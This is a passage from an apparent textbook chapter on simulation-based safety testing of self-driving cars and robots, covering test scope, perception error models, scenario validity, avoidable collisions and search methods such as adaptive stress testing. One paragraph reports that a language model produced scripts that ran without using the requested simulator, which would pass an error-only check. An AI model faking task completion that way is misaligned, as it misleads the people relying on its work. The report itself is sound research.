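Recorded ranges keep the tests close to real behaviour but cut off the extremes. Suppose a tester records 299 pedestrians and takes the fastest as the upper limit on walking speed. By the same arithmetic as for 299 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of pedestrians exceed the limit. But children who run into the road may well be part of that 1%. The calculation also assumes that the recorded pedestrians are a fair sample of those the car will meet. Recordings from a business district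 at noon, for example, won't include many children.

A range can also include the right speeds but miss how the pedestrian moves. Suppose the model has the pedestrian walk steadily at $w$ metres a second, with $w$ between 1 and 2. A real pedestrian who covers 1.5 metres every second matches the model at $w = 1.5$. Another pedestrian who stops halfway, looks at the car and then hurries on may also average 1.5 metres a second, but no value of $w$ reproduces her crossing, however wide the range.

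### Details argued to be irrelevant

Even a careful description usually leaves too many parameters to vary, so engineers fix those they think don't matter. For the traffic jam chauffeur, Dahmen and colleagues varied only three: how far ahead or behind the other car started (up to 10 metres either way), its overtaking speed (1.1 to 2 times that of the tested car), and a headway time of 0.5 to 5 seconds that determined when it cut in. They kept everything else constant, which left 64 runs.

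Those runs were enough to expose a real weakness. All the collisions occurred at short headway times, when the chauffeur's sensors couldn't detect the other car because it wasn't yet completely in front. Because every run used the same fixed conditions, a small test like this can prove that a fault exists under those conditions but not that the conditions are harmless.

Whether a factor matters depends on the system and where it operates. Menzel and colleagues suggest that weather may be irrelevant to a car that parks itself in a garage, although cars bring in water on their tyres and low sun can shine through the entrance. Testers can quickly check a supposedly irrelevant factor by setting it to its extremes and repeating a few dozen runs, particularly ones that the system only just passed.

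Checking one factor at a time can still miss failures that occur only when several factors combine. *AutonomyLens*, a 2026 proposal for testing drones and similar machines, describes each scenario by the system's objective, the surroundings, the moving actors, and the stresses that make the task difficult. Drones have no lanes to follow, so the mission largely sets the scope. In the paper's example, a drone searches for a missing person in a forested canyon under varying wind and satellite reception. It loses the person near dense foliage when gusts and a weak satellite signal coincide. The workflow would then generate related scenarios with stronger gusts, different paths for the person, or an earlier loss of signal.

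The canyon failure involves three factors, so a tester who had tried wind alone and then weak reception alone might have dismissed both. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) observe in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that arguments for the thoroughness of driving tests mostly consider factors one at a time, or at most two or three together. *AutonomyLens* is an early design without measured results, so its example illustrates the problem but doesn't show that the workflow solves it.

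### Testing the planner without the cameras

The scope can be narrowed further by leaving perception out of the test. In a car with separate modules, the perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, and the planner decides how the car should respond to them. A simulator already has the position of every object, so it could give the planner a perfect list. But always having perfect information would make planning easier in the test than on the road.

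A *perception error model* spoils the list in a realistic way. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write $W$ for the true objects and $\tilde{W}$ for the objects as the car perceives them, so that

$$\tilde{W} = W + E, \qquad R = DP(\tilde{W}).$$

Here $E$ is the perception error, $DP$ is the driving policy (the planner), and $R$ is its response. The error model takes $W$ and produces an approximation of $\tilde{W}$. It may delete an object, add one that doesn't exist, label a cyclist as a pedestrian, or shift an object's position. Running the error model takes far less computing than generating camera images and laser readings, which are also hard to simulate accurately.

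*CoPEM* (2022) describes a simple way to build such a model. For each condition that affects perception, engineers specify one rule for whether the system detects an object and another for the size of the errors in the object's position and other details. In the van scenario, "half hidden and within 10 metres" could be one of the conditions.

The timing of the errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second and misses the half-hidden pedestrian in 40% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in the first three images is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. Now suppose that after each miss it has a 90% chance of missing her again, while the overall rate stays at 40%. The chance of three misses at the start becomes $0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 32.4%. Three missed images add 0.3 seconds to the car's reaction time, which in the earlier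 braking example was the difference between stopping short of her and hitting her at 12 mph. A model that matched the 40% rate but treated the misses as independent would underestimate the chance of this delay by a factor of about five.

Piazzoni and colleagues cite an argument that testers don't need photographic realism to study a car's behaviour, as long as the errors that reach the planner follow the same distribution as real ones. That condition is hard to meet. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) report that simple error models miss some of the ways detectors go wrong. They trained a more flexible model to imitate modern detectors and used it to stress-test a learned planner, whose collision rate rose by up to 85%. Because they were looking for errors that would make the planner fail, the figure shows how sensitive it is to bad information, not how often it would crash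 on the road.

Some errors arise from physical details that nobody thought to measure. Dahmen and colleagues also simulated a satellite approaching another using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In some of the 45 runs, the satellite never set off because the target's solar panel, which reflects the laser poorly, hid the rest of the target. In others, it detected the panel too late and hit it. An idealised sensor that ignored how materials reflect light would not have reproduced the detection failure. An error model would have included it only if someone had already measured the sensor against a panel at that angle.

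Testing the planner alone therefore supports the claim that it responds safely to errors like these, but gives no evidence that the cameras will notice the pedestrian. Tools for this kind of testing may add further restrictions. In *PlannerForge* (2026), which uses language-model agents to prepare tests for motion planners, the other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the tested car. The test requests used to evaluate its scenario editing also came mostly from German roads.

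### A few tasks in a mock environment

Robot developers often narrow the scope by picking a few key tasks and building a place to test them. For example, Myllyaho and colleagues describe a mock mine that reproduced the difficulties a robot would face underground and made the robot easier to observe than in a real mine.

Narrowing the scope this way can leave problems undetected, as it did with the care-home robot. Its laboratory had none of the care centre's obstacles or noise, and the runs there didn't reveal that people would respond to "touch me" by touching the robot anywhere instead of on its screen. The list of tasks described what the robot should do, but this problem lay in how people responded. The laboratory runs supported the claim that the robot could find and recognise someone in a simple room, but not the claim that the person could then operate it.

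Even a close copy of the real setting can change how people behave. In another case from the review, researchers tested a phone app that used students' heartbeats to choose music to help them concentrate. The students used the app as intended, but in a laboratory, which was probably a strange place to study, and not necessarily when they were ready to work. The researchers could learn whether the app measured a heartbeat and picked a song, but much less about whether it would help someone at home.

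The care-home developers found their problem because they also tested outside the laboratory. Every paper in the review that combined several validation methods included a trial of the actual system. Narrow tests are much less risky as a first stage, when a wider test can still reveal their errors, than as the last stage before release.

### From twelve parameters to four

Applied to the parked van, the cuts work out as follows.

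| Cut | Parameters removed or fixed | Left | What the runs can no longer show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD: dry streets, daylight, 25-mph limit | Rain, fog, grip | 9 | That the car copes with wet roads or poor visibility |
| One requirement: no contact with the pedestrian | Car behind | 8 | That its braking doesn't cause a rear-end collision |
| Details argued to be irrelevant | Type of van, pedestrian's starting position | 6 | That it copes with a low car, or with a child who gets out of a door |
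| Planner alone, with an error model | Clothing colour, angle of the sun | 4 | That the cameras notice her in dark clothes or against low sun |

The four remaining parameters are those in the set $X$ above. Suppose the tester tries ten speeds for the car, six distances, five walking speeds and four gaps:

$$10 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 = 1{,}200.$$

At 10 seconds each, the runs take 3 hours and 20 minutes on one computer. Because the error model makes random mistakes, passing each scenario once is weak evidence. Running each scenario 299 times, to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, takes 358,800 runs, which a thousand computers could finish in an hour.

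The table doesn't list several claims that the runs can't support. The fastest pedestrian walks at 2 metres a second, so the runs don't test how the car responds to a sprinting child. They also include no pedestrians who hesitate and no roadworks. The share of runs that the car passes isn't a success rate for real streets, because the grid gives every combination equal weight, however rare it is in traffic.

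The tester also sets the car's speed, so the test can't show whether the planner would have slowed down before reaching the van, which was NHTSA's question about the Santa Monica crash. If the speeds run from 2 to 11 metres a second in steps of 1, and the distances from 2 to 12 metres in steps of 2, there are 60 combinations. Under the illustrative braking figures, the car can't stop before the pedestrian's line of movement in 19 of them, or 380 of the 1,200 runs. A careful driver would avoid many of these situations by slowing down before the van.

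### Can the car be kept inside the tested scope?

A critic could say that narrowing the scope removes the difficulty only by definition, because the street is as complicated as before and the tester is just ignoring most of it.

Developers can justify some of the cuts by limiting the car to the conditions they tested. Evidence from a narrow set of tests can then be enough. For example, if they tested the car only in dry daylight at up to 25 mph, they can program it to refuse to drive in rain or darkness and never to go faster. The original Regulation 157 worked this way, which was practical because a car can measure its own speed and check a map for the type of road.

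The reply holds if the car can detect that it is about to leave the tested conditions and can still do something safe then. A clock is enough to keep it off the road at night. A sudden cloudburst is harder to handle, because the car may already be on a busy street, and the manoeuvre that takes it out of traffic then needs testing in the rain. Myllyaho and colleagues describe several ways to enforce such limits. One simulated car had a backup controller that overrode the main one and slowed the car whenever the vehicle in front was too close. Other systems only alert a human, which may be too slow in an emergency. Few of the 90 papers reported any such safeguard, and those that did gave little detail.

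The form in which engineers write scenarios can also make monitoring harder, where monitoring means checking whether an observed course of events belongs to a given scenario. Neurohr and colleagues consider logical scenarios unsuitable for this. To check whether a real pedestrian's movements fall within the tested ranges, the car would have to infer which model and parameter values could have produced them. Abstract scenarios suit monitoring better because software can check events against their constraints directly. A developer who tests with logical scenarios may therefore need abstract ones to check whether real events stay within the tested limits.

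Operating rules cannot justify the remaining cuts. No rule can stop a child from running at 4 metres a second or make her wear a bright coat. The developer also cannot control which types of van the car meets, and a car that would not pass unfamiliar vans would be of little use. In these cases, the tester has to widen the ranges or show by experiment that the fixed detail makes no difference.

Developers can sometimes restrict the car so that its safety depends less on an assumption about other people. For example, a rule could slow it to 3 metres a second beside parked vehicles near a school. At that speed, it needs only 1.2 metres to stop under the illustrative figures, compared with 5.65 metres at the speed in the Santa Monica crash. The rule would therefore protect many pedestrians whose behaviour nobody simulated, including some who run. Passengers would have a slower journey, and the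 developers would have to check that other drivers don't respond by overtaking dangerously.

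## What makes a simulated scenario meaningful?

A scenario can lie inside a carefully chosen scope and still produce a result that means very little. The pedestrian might step out so close to the car that nothing could save her, or so far away that any car would stop. A simulator will run both versions and record a verdict for each. Before such a verdict counts as evidence about the car, the scenario should meet six conditions:

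1. The scene is physically possible. The pedestrian doesn't go from standing still to 10 metres a second in one stride.
2. The other actors behave plausibly. She doesn't lurk behind the van until the car is close enough to hit her.
3. The scenario lies inside the stated scope. A car approved only for dry streets doesn't need to pass on ice.
4. It bears on a requirement, such as avoiding contact with pedestrians.
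5. Somebody, or some rule, can decide whether the run passed.
6. The outcome can tell a good system from a bad one.

A scenario can meet most of these criteria and still be useless. For example, a scenario in which a pedestrian appears 200 metres ahead in daylight meets the first five, but almost every car would pass the test.

### Scenarios that run and scenarios that fit their brief

A scenario that runs without an error may not be the one the tester asked for. *IR-SIM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between running and matching the request for a robot simulator. The researchers wrote thirteen briefs, one of which has a robot crossing a ten-metre room while four pedestrians walk back and forth across its path. Language models built each scene three times without being able to run anything. A checking program then recorded whether each scene ran and whether it met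 every point of the brief, including the obstacles, the robots' sensors and the pedestrians' movements.

Claude Sonnet 5, the smaller of the two models, made 39 attempts using the simulator's ordinary documentation. Of these, 37 ran but only 24 met the brief. The attempts passed 92.7% of the individual checks on average, so most of the faulty scenes were nearly right. People made similar mistakes. Five participants each wrote a simple scene with one robot and five obstacles. All five scenes ran, but two failed the checks because of errors such as a misplaced obstacle or a wrong starting direction.

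The larger model failed four times with another simulator, PyRoboSim. In three of those cases, its script simulated the scene without using PyRoboSim at all. These scripts ran and recorded the robots' movements, so a tester who only looked for error messages would have accepted them.

A package of instructions and tested examples raised the smaller model's score to 37 valid scenes out of 39. Han and colleagues call this an upper bound, because they had refined the package on failures from the same families of briefs.

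A scenario can also meet its brief without meeting the six conditions, because the brief can be pointless or unrealistic. The checks in this study required the robots to avoid collisions. That makes sense for a working demonstration, but a tester who accepted only collision-free runs as valid would discard the failures the test was meant to find.

### Consistent scenes can still mislead

Automatic checks can also catch scenes whose parts don't fit together. In *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems*, Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026) trained a generative model to continue simulated histories of an infrastructure network. The network's nodes represent things such as power supply, communications and repair capacity, and its edges represent dependencies. The model received eight time steps and generated the next sixteen. Each continuation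 was then tested against a separate set of rules, one of which capped the reliability of communications according to the state of the power supply.

In a network with 9 nodes and 16 edges, 99.7% of the continuations passed, compared with 84.4% in one with 15 nodes and 37 edges. Nearly all the failures broke a dependency rule, meaning that each value looked reasonable by itself but the combination was impossible. A driving test would have a similar fault if it simulated a wet road with dry-weather grip.

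The larger network also had more levels of dependency and different settings, so the experiment doesn't show that size alone caused the drop. Both networks were artificial. The simulator that produced the training data also broke the rules in 3.0% of its own histories for the smaller network and 5.1% for the larger.

Scenarios can pass the checks even if the rules are incomplete, the simulator doesn't resemble a real network, or the generated scenarios get the frequency of events wrong. For the smaller network, the probability of reaching a high level of service differed by about 74 percentage points on average between the generated scenarios and the original simulator, even though almost every scenario had passed. Discarding the scenarios that failed barely changed the difference. A tester who used these scenarios to estimate how often service would recover would have been badly wrong.

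### When the right answer changes

Many generators produce new tests by altering existing ones and assuming that the right answer stays the same. Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined that assumption for image recognition in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and, where a generator could handle them, everyday objects. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very odd and still obviously be a dog.

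Two automated validators accepted 84% of the images. They agreed with human assessors 78% of the time, but did worse in some cases. For example, they accepted all of one generator's images of everyday objects, while the human assessors accepted only 60% of the ones they agreed on among themselves.

The labels were a bigger problem. Every house-number image started as a 5. People judged 90% of one generator's images to be valid house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. If the altered image now looks like a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the test records a failure even though the classifier is right. Across all five generators, about 38% of the valid house-number images kept their original label.

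Driving tests can go wrong in the same way. If a generator moves a pedestrian sideways by a metre, she may end up on the pavement instead of in the road, and a car that drives past her should no longer fail the test. Tests built from crash reports can instead use traffic rules to decide whether a car passes, as in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026). The pipeline's automatic counts of rule violations matched those of human assessors in most cases. This is encouraging, although equal counts don't prove that the pipeline and the assessors identified the same violations.

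Some test methods have no explicit requirement. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes observing a violation from inferring risk from an indirect measure such as time to collision. A near miss may deserve investigation, but it is a failure only if it breaks a requirement that defines how near is too near. Unreliable simulators also make it harder to judge whether a test passed. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) lists flakiness, where repeated runs of the same test can give different results, among the main difficulties of simulation-based testing.

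### Who caused the crash?

Many simulated crashes result from reckless behaviour by the other vehicles. Li and colleagues collected counts from earlier studies. In one test method, the other vehicles started in random positions and drove at constant speed, and they were at fault in all 1,109 crashes. They were also at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes found by the test generator AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 found by another generator, DriveFuzz. The counts come from separate studies, so they aren't a fair way to rank the tools, but they show that a generator can find far more crashes than there are faults in the tested car.

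Li and colleagues use the term *false rejection* for failing a car in a situation that it could not have handled. They argue that making the other vehicles intelligent enough to challenge the car while always leaving it a way out is as complex as designing a safe autopilot. Instead, they concentrate on situations in which the tested car has to give way, such as joining a main road. The vehicles on the main road have priority and don't need to react, so they can follow fixed paths. If the tested car pulls out in front of one of them and they crash, the tested car is responsible.

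Li and colleagues' analysis works well for junctions but covers only part of what a city car has to handle, because it is restricted to conditions in which everyone else obeys the traffic rules. A car that operates near schools also has to deal with a child who runs into the road, even if she is breaking those rules.

Whether a car is at fault for a collision is a separate question from whether it could have avoided it. UN Regulation 157 forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Suppose that in a simulated scenario someone steps out by a van near a school at the end of the day. A tester applying this standard needs to ask whether a careful designer would expect that, and whether the car could have prevented the collision. A careful designer surely would expect it, but deciding whether the car could have prevented the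 collision takes some calculation.

### Could the car have avoided it?

A car travelling at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before it brakes and a braking rate $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 10.4 metres during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and another 13.8 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs about 24 metres to stop. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and the car hits her at about 41 km/h.

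But the car could still have avoided the collision a few seconds earlier. If it had approached the van at 36 km/h, it would have stopped in 14.6 metres, just short of her. The run therefore tests the car's earlier choice of speed rather than its reaction, provided the run begins early enough for the car to make that choice.

Whether a collision is avoidable also depends on the vehicle and the starting moment one assumes. With a delay of less than 0.09 seconds, the car could stop from 50 km/h within 15 metres, and with enough free road beside it, it might steer around her.

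*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions, turns this into a simple rule. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in a period before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ metres}, \qquad a = 6.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

At 50 km/h the second limit is 16.3 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, which would add another 10.4 metres for the car above. A collision with an obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead can therefore count as avoidable even though that car could not have stopped in time. Five metres of free space to the side also doesn't guarantee that the car could have moved there in time.

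The share of avoidable collisions also varied with the system under test. Under this rule, 39.8% of collisions were avoidable when the built-in traffic controller of CARLA, an open driving simulator, drove the car, and 84.1% were avoidable when a learned driving model drove it in the same set-up. The test with the learned model was exploratory, but it suggests that a generator's success at finding useful crashes with one driving system may not carry over to another.

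A more direct way to show that a collision was avoidable is to find a version of the car that avoids it. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues took this approach in *Generating avoidable collision scenarios for testing autonomous driving systems* (2020). Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, summarise the approach as optimising the driving system's configuration to avoid problematic scenarios. In the van example, a tester might repeat the run with a setting that makes the car pass parked vehicles more slowly. If the collision no longer happens, the tester has evidence that it was avoidable and a possible fix.

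*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) also separates avoidable from unavoidable accidents, in simulated junctions with several road users. It uses counterfactual analysis, which means working out what would have happened if something in the run had been different, to look for defects specific to the planner. Developers would have to correct these defects before deployment.

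If a search finds a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, the simulated car could have avoided it. If the search finds none, the collision may be unavoidable, or the search may have missed the right manoeuvre. Li and colleagues similarly point out that methods that use a reference driver to decide which tests are fair can discard difficult but manageable situations because the reference driver wasn't good enough to handle them.

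### Tests that separate good cars from bad ones

An avoidable collision makes a useful test only if some cars would avoid it and others wouldn't. For example, two cars might both approach the van at 50 km/h and brake at 7 m/s², one after a delay of 0.2 seconds and the other after 0.75 seconds.

| Pedestrian appears at | Car with 0.2 s delay | Car with 0.75 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Hits her at 34 km/h | Hits her at 50 km/h |
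| 15 m | Hits her at 17 km/h | Hits her at 41 km/h |
| 20 m | Stops | Hits her at 28 km/h |
| 30 m | Stops | Stops |

If the rule is "no contact", only the test at 20 metres gives different results for the two cars. Both would get the same result in the other three tests, even if each were run a million times.

If the tester records the speed at impact, the tests at 10 and 15 metres are also informative. At 15 metres, the quicker car hits the pedestrian at less than half the speed of the slower one, which could make her injuries much less severe. So testers shouldn't automatically discard unavoidable collisions, because these can show how much a car reduced the harm.

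A test can also fail to distinguish a careful car from a reckless one. Li and colleagues describe a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without changing its behaviour. A car that ignored traffic lights would pass too, an error they call *false acceptance*. A better test would turn the light amber while the car still has room to stop, so that a careful car would behave differently from a reckless one.

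### Critical or realistic?

Testers want situations that are difficult enough to expose faults, but the easiest way to make a situation difficult is often to make it unrealistic. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), researchers commonly judge generated scenarios by the failures they cause. This can encourage unrealistic scenarios, because when every crash scores the same, one caused by a lorry swerving across three lanes counts as much as one caused by a subtle failure of judgement. Some studies add checks on realism, such as whether a plausible driving solution exists or how much of a generated path stays within the drivable area. Others ask people to judge. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers rated the movements of surrounding vehicles.

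Extreme tests can still be useful. They can include rare behaviour that recorded ranges leave out, which may cause the worst accidents. An implausible scenario can also expose a real defect. For example, a car might lose track of a simulated pedestrian who changes direction three times in two seconds. Hardly anyone crosses a road like that, but the same fault might make the car lose track of a child who turns back for a ball. Engineers can repair the tracking software without knowing how often either event occurs.

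Testing would also be more efficient if a car that passed the hardest tests could be trusted to pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues call this property *rationality* and warn that testers often assume it. They tested eight openly available autopilots and report that most lacked either this property or the consistency needed to generalise from one starting point to another. A car that avoids a sprinting pedestrian may therefore still hit one who walks, so testers can't skip the milder scenarios because a car passed the extreme ones.

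It is difficult to define what makes one scenario harder than another. Li and colleagues note that dense traffic may move more slowly, which can reduce the risk, so adding vehicles to a road does not necessarily make it more dangerous.

The case against extreme tests is strongest when developers use them to set priorities. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead once in every 10,000 miles, and the car hits them one time in a thousand, which makes one collision every 10 million miles. Suppose someone also sprints out at 8 metres a second once in every 10 billion miles, and the car always hits them. The sprinting test has a failure rate of 100% and looks far worse in a report, but the other fault causes a thousand times as many collisions. If a developer fixes the sprinting fault by making the car brake for anyone who moves quickly near the kerb, the extra braking might cause enough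 rear-end collisions to increase the total.

The difference in these figures comes from *exposure*, which is how often a situation occurs in real operation. Testers rarely know it precisely for unusual events, and the engineers at the carmaker who doubted the realism of generated scenarios had reason to want better evidence. But a tester can often find out whether an extreme failure matters by making the scenario more ordinary. If the car hits a pedestrian running at 8 metres a second, the next runs could use 6, 4 and 2. A failure that persists at 4 metres a second could affect children who run into the road, while one that disappears at 7 may not affect any real pedestrian.

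It also helps to count valid failures of the driving system separately from duplicates, invalid scenarios and artefacts of the generator. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes this for simulators based on world models, which are learned models that generate the next moments of a scene, and doesn't automatically count a dangerous-looking event as test evidence. If a generator produces 500 crashes, of which 300 are near copies of one another and another 150 involve a vehicle that appears from nowhere, the developers have at most 51 distinct failures to explain, one from the near copies and 50 from the remaining crashes.

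## How are the test cases chosen within the scope?

Testers choose concrete scenarios either to find failures so that developers can repair them or to estimate how often the system will fail. To find failures, they can provoke the system in any way that exposes a genuine fault. To estimate how often it will fail, they also need to know how common each tested situation is. People often confuse the two aims because both kinds of test produce a percentage of failed runs. But if a car crashes in 30% of scenarios that somebody picked for their difficulty, that percentage depends on the choice of scenarios as much as on the car, so it doesn't show how often the car would crash in service. A collection of 500 simulated crashes doesn't show this either, because engineers have usually set the scenario generator to look for crashes.

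### Grids and pairs

In a full grid, the tester picks a few values for each parameter and runs every combination, as in the 1,200 runs for the van's four remaining parameters. The results are easy to chart and show roughly where the failures lie, but varying more than a few parameters takes too many runs.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs because it only requires every pair of values to occur together at least once. Suppose a tester varies the weather (dry or rain), the light (day or night) and the parked vehicle (van or bus). The full grid has eight combinations, but four runs contain every pair:

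- dry, day, van
- dry, night, bus
- rain, day, bus
- rain, night, van

Testing every combination of twelve parameters with ten values each would take a trillion runs. Pairwise testing needs at least 100, because any two parameters have 100 pairs of values and a run can contain only one of those pairs. A standard construction covers every pair for all twelve parameters in 121 runs.

Random runs also cover the pairs fairly quickly, as Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paracosm*, which describes a tool for programming driving tests. The twelve parameters have 6,600 pairs of values, and about 1,200 random runs have at least a 95% chance of including them all. For continuous quantities such as fog density, Majumdar and colleagues use sequences of values that spread out evenly, because a fixed number of random draws can leave large gaps.

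If every pairwise run passes, no pair of the tested values is enough to cause a failure. A fault that needs three values at once, like the drone's failure in the canyon, can still go undetected. The four runs above don't include a bus on a rainy night. Any three ten-valued parameters have 1,000 combinations, so covering them all would take at least 1,000 runs, and 121 runs cover at most 121 of them.

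### Random draws that follow exposure

To estimate a failure rate, the tester can draw concrete scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, and count the failures. Researchers call this plain Monte Carlo sampling. A grid or a set of pairs can't provide this rate, because both ignore how often each combination occurs.

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails and $n$ the number of runs. The relative standard error, which is the typical size of the random error as a fraction of $p$, is

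$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability $p$ with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. The expected number of failures in $n$ runs is $np$, so if $p = 10^{-5}$, the tester needs about ten million runs.

Researchers occasionally run a very large number of simulations to collect failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) ran roughly 800 million simulations of a simple driving model at a junction over three weeks and obtained 5,020 failures, to use as a reference for checking faster methods. The simulator was very simple, and a developer who needs several seconds for each run couldn't do the same.

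Plain sampling may find no failures in a better driving system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). It had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours. By the zero-failure formula, this result rules out only failure probabilities above about 0.15% per run, and it gives the developers no failures to fix.

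### Searching for a smaller margin

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. It needs a measure of how close the car came to failing, because a "pass" alone doesn't show which runs were closer to failure.

In the van example, the pedestrian might appear 10 metres ahead of a car with the same illustrative braking figures as before (a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s²). The car stops 7.2 metres short of her path at 5 metres a second, 3.8 metres short at 8, and 0.9 metres short at 10. All three runs pass, but the margin shrinks as the speed rises, so a search would next try 11 metres a second, where the car needs 10.8 metres to stop and hits her.

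Real searches involve several parameters and margins that don't shrink so steadily. In *Finding Needles in Haystack*, Maqbool and Roßmann (2023) searched for dangerous cut-ins, meaning runs in which the time to collision fell below one second. They varied the other car's starting position, its relative speed and the moment it changed lanes. They began with a grid of 64 runs and fitted a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. Their program then used the model to generate several plausible versions of how the result depends on the settings, and tested the settings that looked most dangerous in each version. This procedure, a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, uses some runs to test near settings already known to be dangerous and others to test where the predictions are still uncertain. Six rounds of ten runs brought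 the total to 124.

Many of the tools in the survey by Zhong and colleagues search with evolutionary algorithms, which recombine and alter the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Several use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a safer scenario so that the search doesn't get stuck.

A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none is hard to interpret because the program may have settled in the wrong part of the space. The safety measure can also misdirect the search. For example, a search that minimised only time to collision would have missed the close cut-in in the traffic-jam test by Dahmen and colleagues.

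### Adaptive stress testing

A search over a few fixed parameters can't easily find a failure that depends on a chain of small errors. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for such chains by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose a disturbance at every moment of a run. It favours the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, the disturbance was an error in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. At each step, the learning program received the logarithm of that error's probability as its reward. Under the bell-shaped distribution the researchers used, an error of one standard deviation lowers this reward by 0.5 compared with no error, and an error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5. A run that ended without a collision received a large penalty, which grew with the smallest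 distance between the vehicles. The program thus learned to cause collisions while avoiding very improbable errors where it could.

After 1,000 training runs, the method produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. That figure measures how well the search finds collisions. In preliminary trials, the share of runs that ended in collisions ranged from 3% to 100% as the researchers changed the search settings one at a time.

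The realism of the failures also depends on the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues assumed that the standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 metre plus 2 centimetres per metre of distance, rather than measuring a sensor. They treated this as the worst performance that a specification would allow, so their collisions show what could go wrong with a sensor that only just met the specification. A better sensor should cause fewer collisions.

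### Many copies of one failure

Critics object that a search returns the same failure over and over, and the truck study supports their objection. Nearly all the adaptive stress testing runs ended in collisions, but Warner and colleagues report that the collisions followed a similar pattern. Once the program had learned one way to make the truck crash, there was little to gain from looking for another.

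They also tried a method designed to find more varied failures. It starts with 500 random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, and uses them to train a *diffusion model*, a type of generative model often used to produce images. The model generates new sequences, and the selection and training are repeated on these. In 300 test runs the method caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and much more probable under the assumed errors. Each collision cost about 52 cents of computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

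Warner and colleagues attributed only five of the nine collisions to the planner, because in the other four the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Five collisions are a small sample for judging variety.

Variety can also be part of the search objective. In at least six of the 32 papers in the 2021 survey, the goal was to find failures that were both critical and diverse, for example by requiring a minimum distance between the parameter values of different failures. Maqbool and Roßmann gave every scenario that fell below one second the same score, so that their program would not favour the single worst case. They then fitted a probability distribution to the dangerous settings and could draw any number of new scenarios from it.

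Researchers comparing such methods need to score variety separately from the number of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses separate scores for the share of runs that fail, how well the failures match the common types, and how much of the full range of failures they include. The last two scores require a large reference set of failures from plain sampling, so they are most practical for systems that fail fairly often.

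Test cases with different parameter values can still expose the same fault. A car with a slow brake controller might hit a pedestrian, a cyclist and a stopped lorry, and a diversity score would count these as three dissimilar crashes although they have one cause. Grouping the failures can help. Warner and colleagues found three main patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing, and when they replayed a typical sequence of errors from the groups, the collisions recurred. Developers can then repair the suspected cause of one group and rerun the others. Any crashes that disappear probably had the same cause.

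### Writing the scenario as a program

Before software can choose test cases, somebody has to describe what it may vary. *Scenic* is a programming language for writing such descriptions. *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming* (Kim, 2023) gives an example in which a badly parked car pulls out in front of the tested one. The program places the parked car half a metre from a random visible point on the kerb and turns it 10 to 20 degrees to either side. It also requires the two cars to start less than 20 metres apart. Each time the program runs, it draws a scene that satisfies these conditions, sends it to the simulator, and supplies the other actors' actions step by step in response to what happens.

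A companion toolkit, *VerifAI*, chooses the values. It can draw them at random, spread them evenly, or search with methods such as Bayesian optimisation and simulated annealing. A monitor checks each run against the requirements, and the toolkit records the failures in a table, where it can group similar ones. Kim describes an extension that runs several simulations in parallel and ranks the requirements, so that avoiding a collision can count for more than obeying a minor traffic rule.

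A tester can search a Scenic program's scenarios for failures, or sample them at random to estimate a failure rate. That rate applies to the distribution written into the program, which may bear little resemblance to real traffic. For example, a program might draw the angle of a badly parked car uniformly from 10 to 20 degrees, but nobody has shown that real cars are parked at those angles equally often. To estimate a rate for real streets, the tester has to replace such ranges with measured frequencies.

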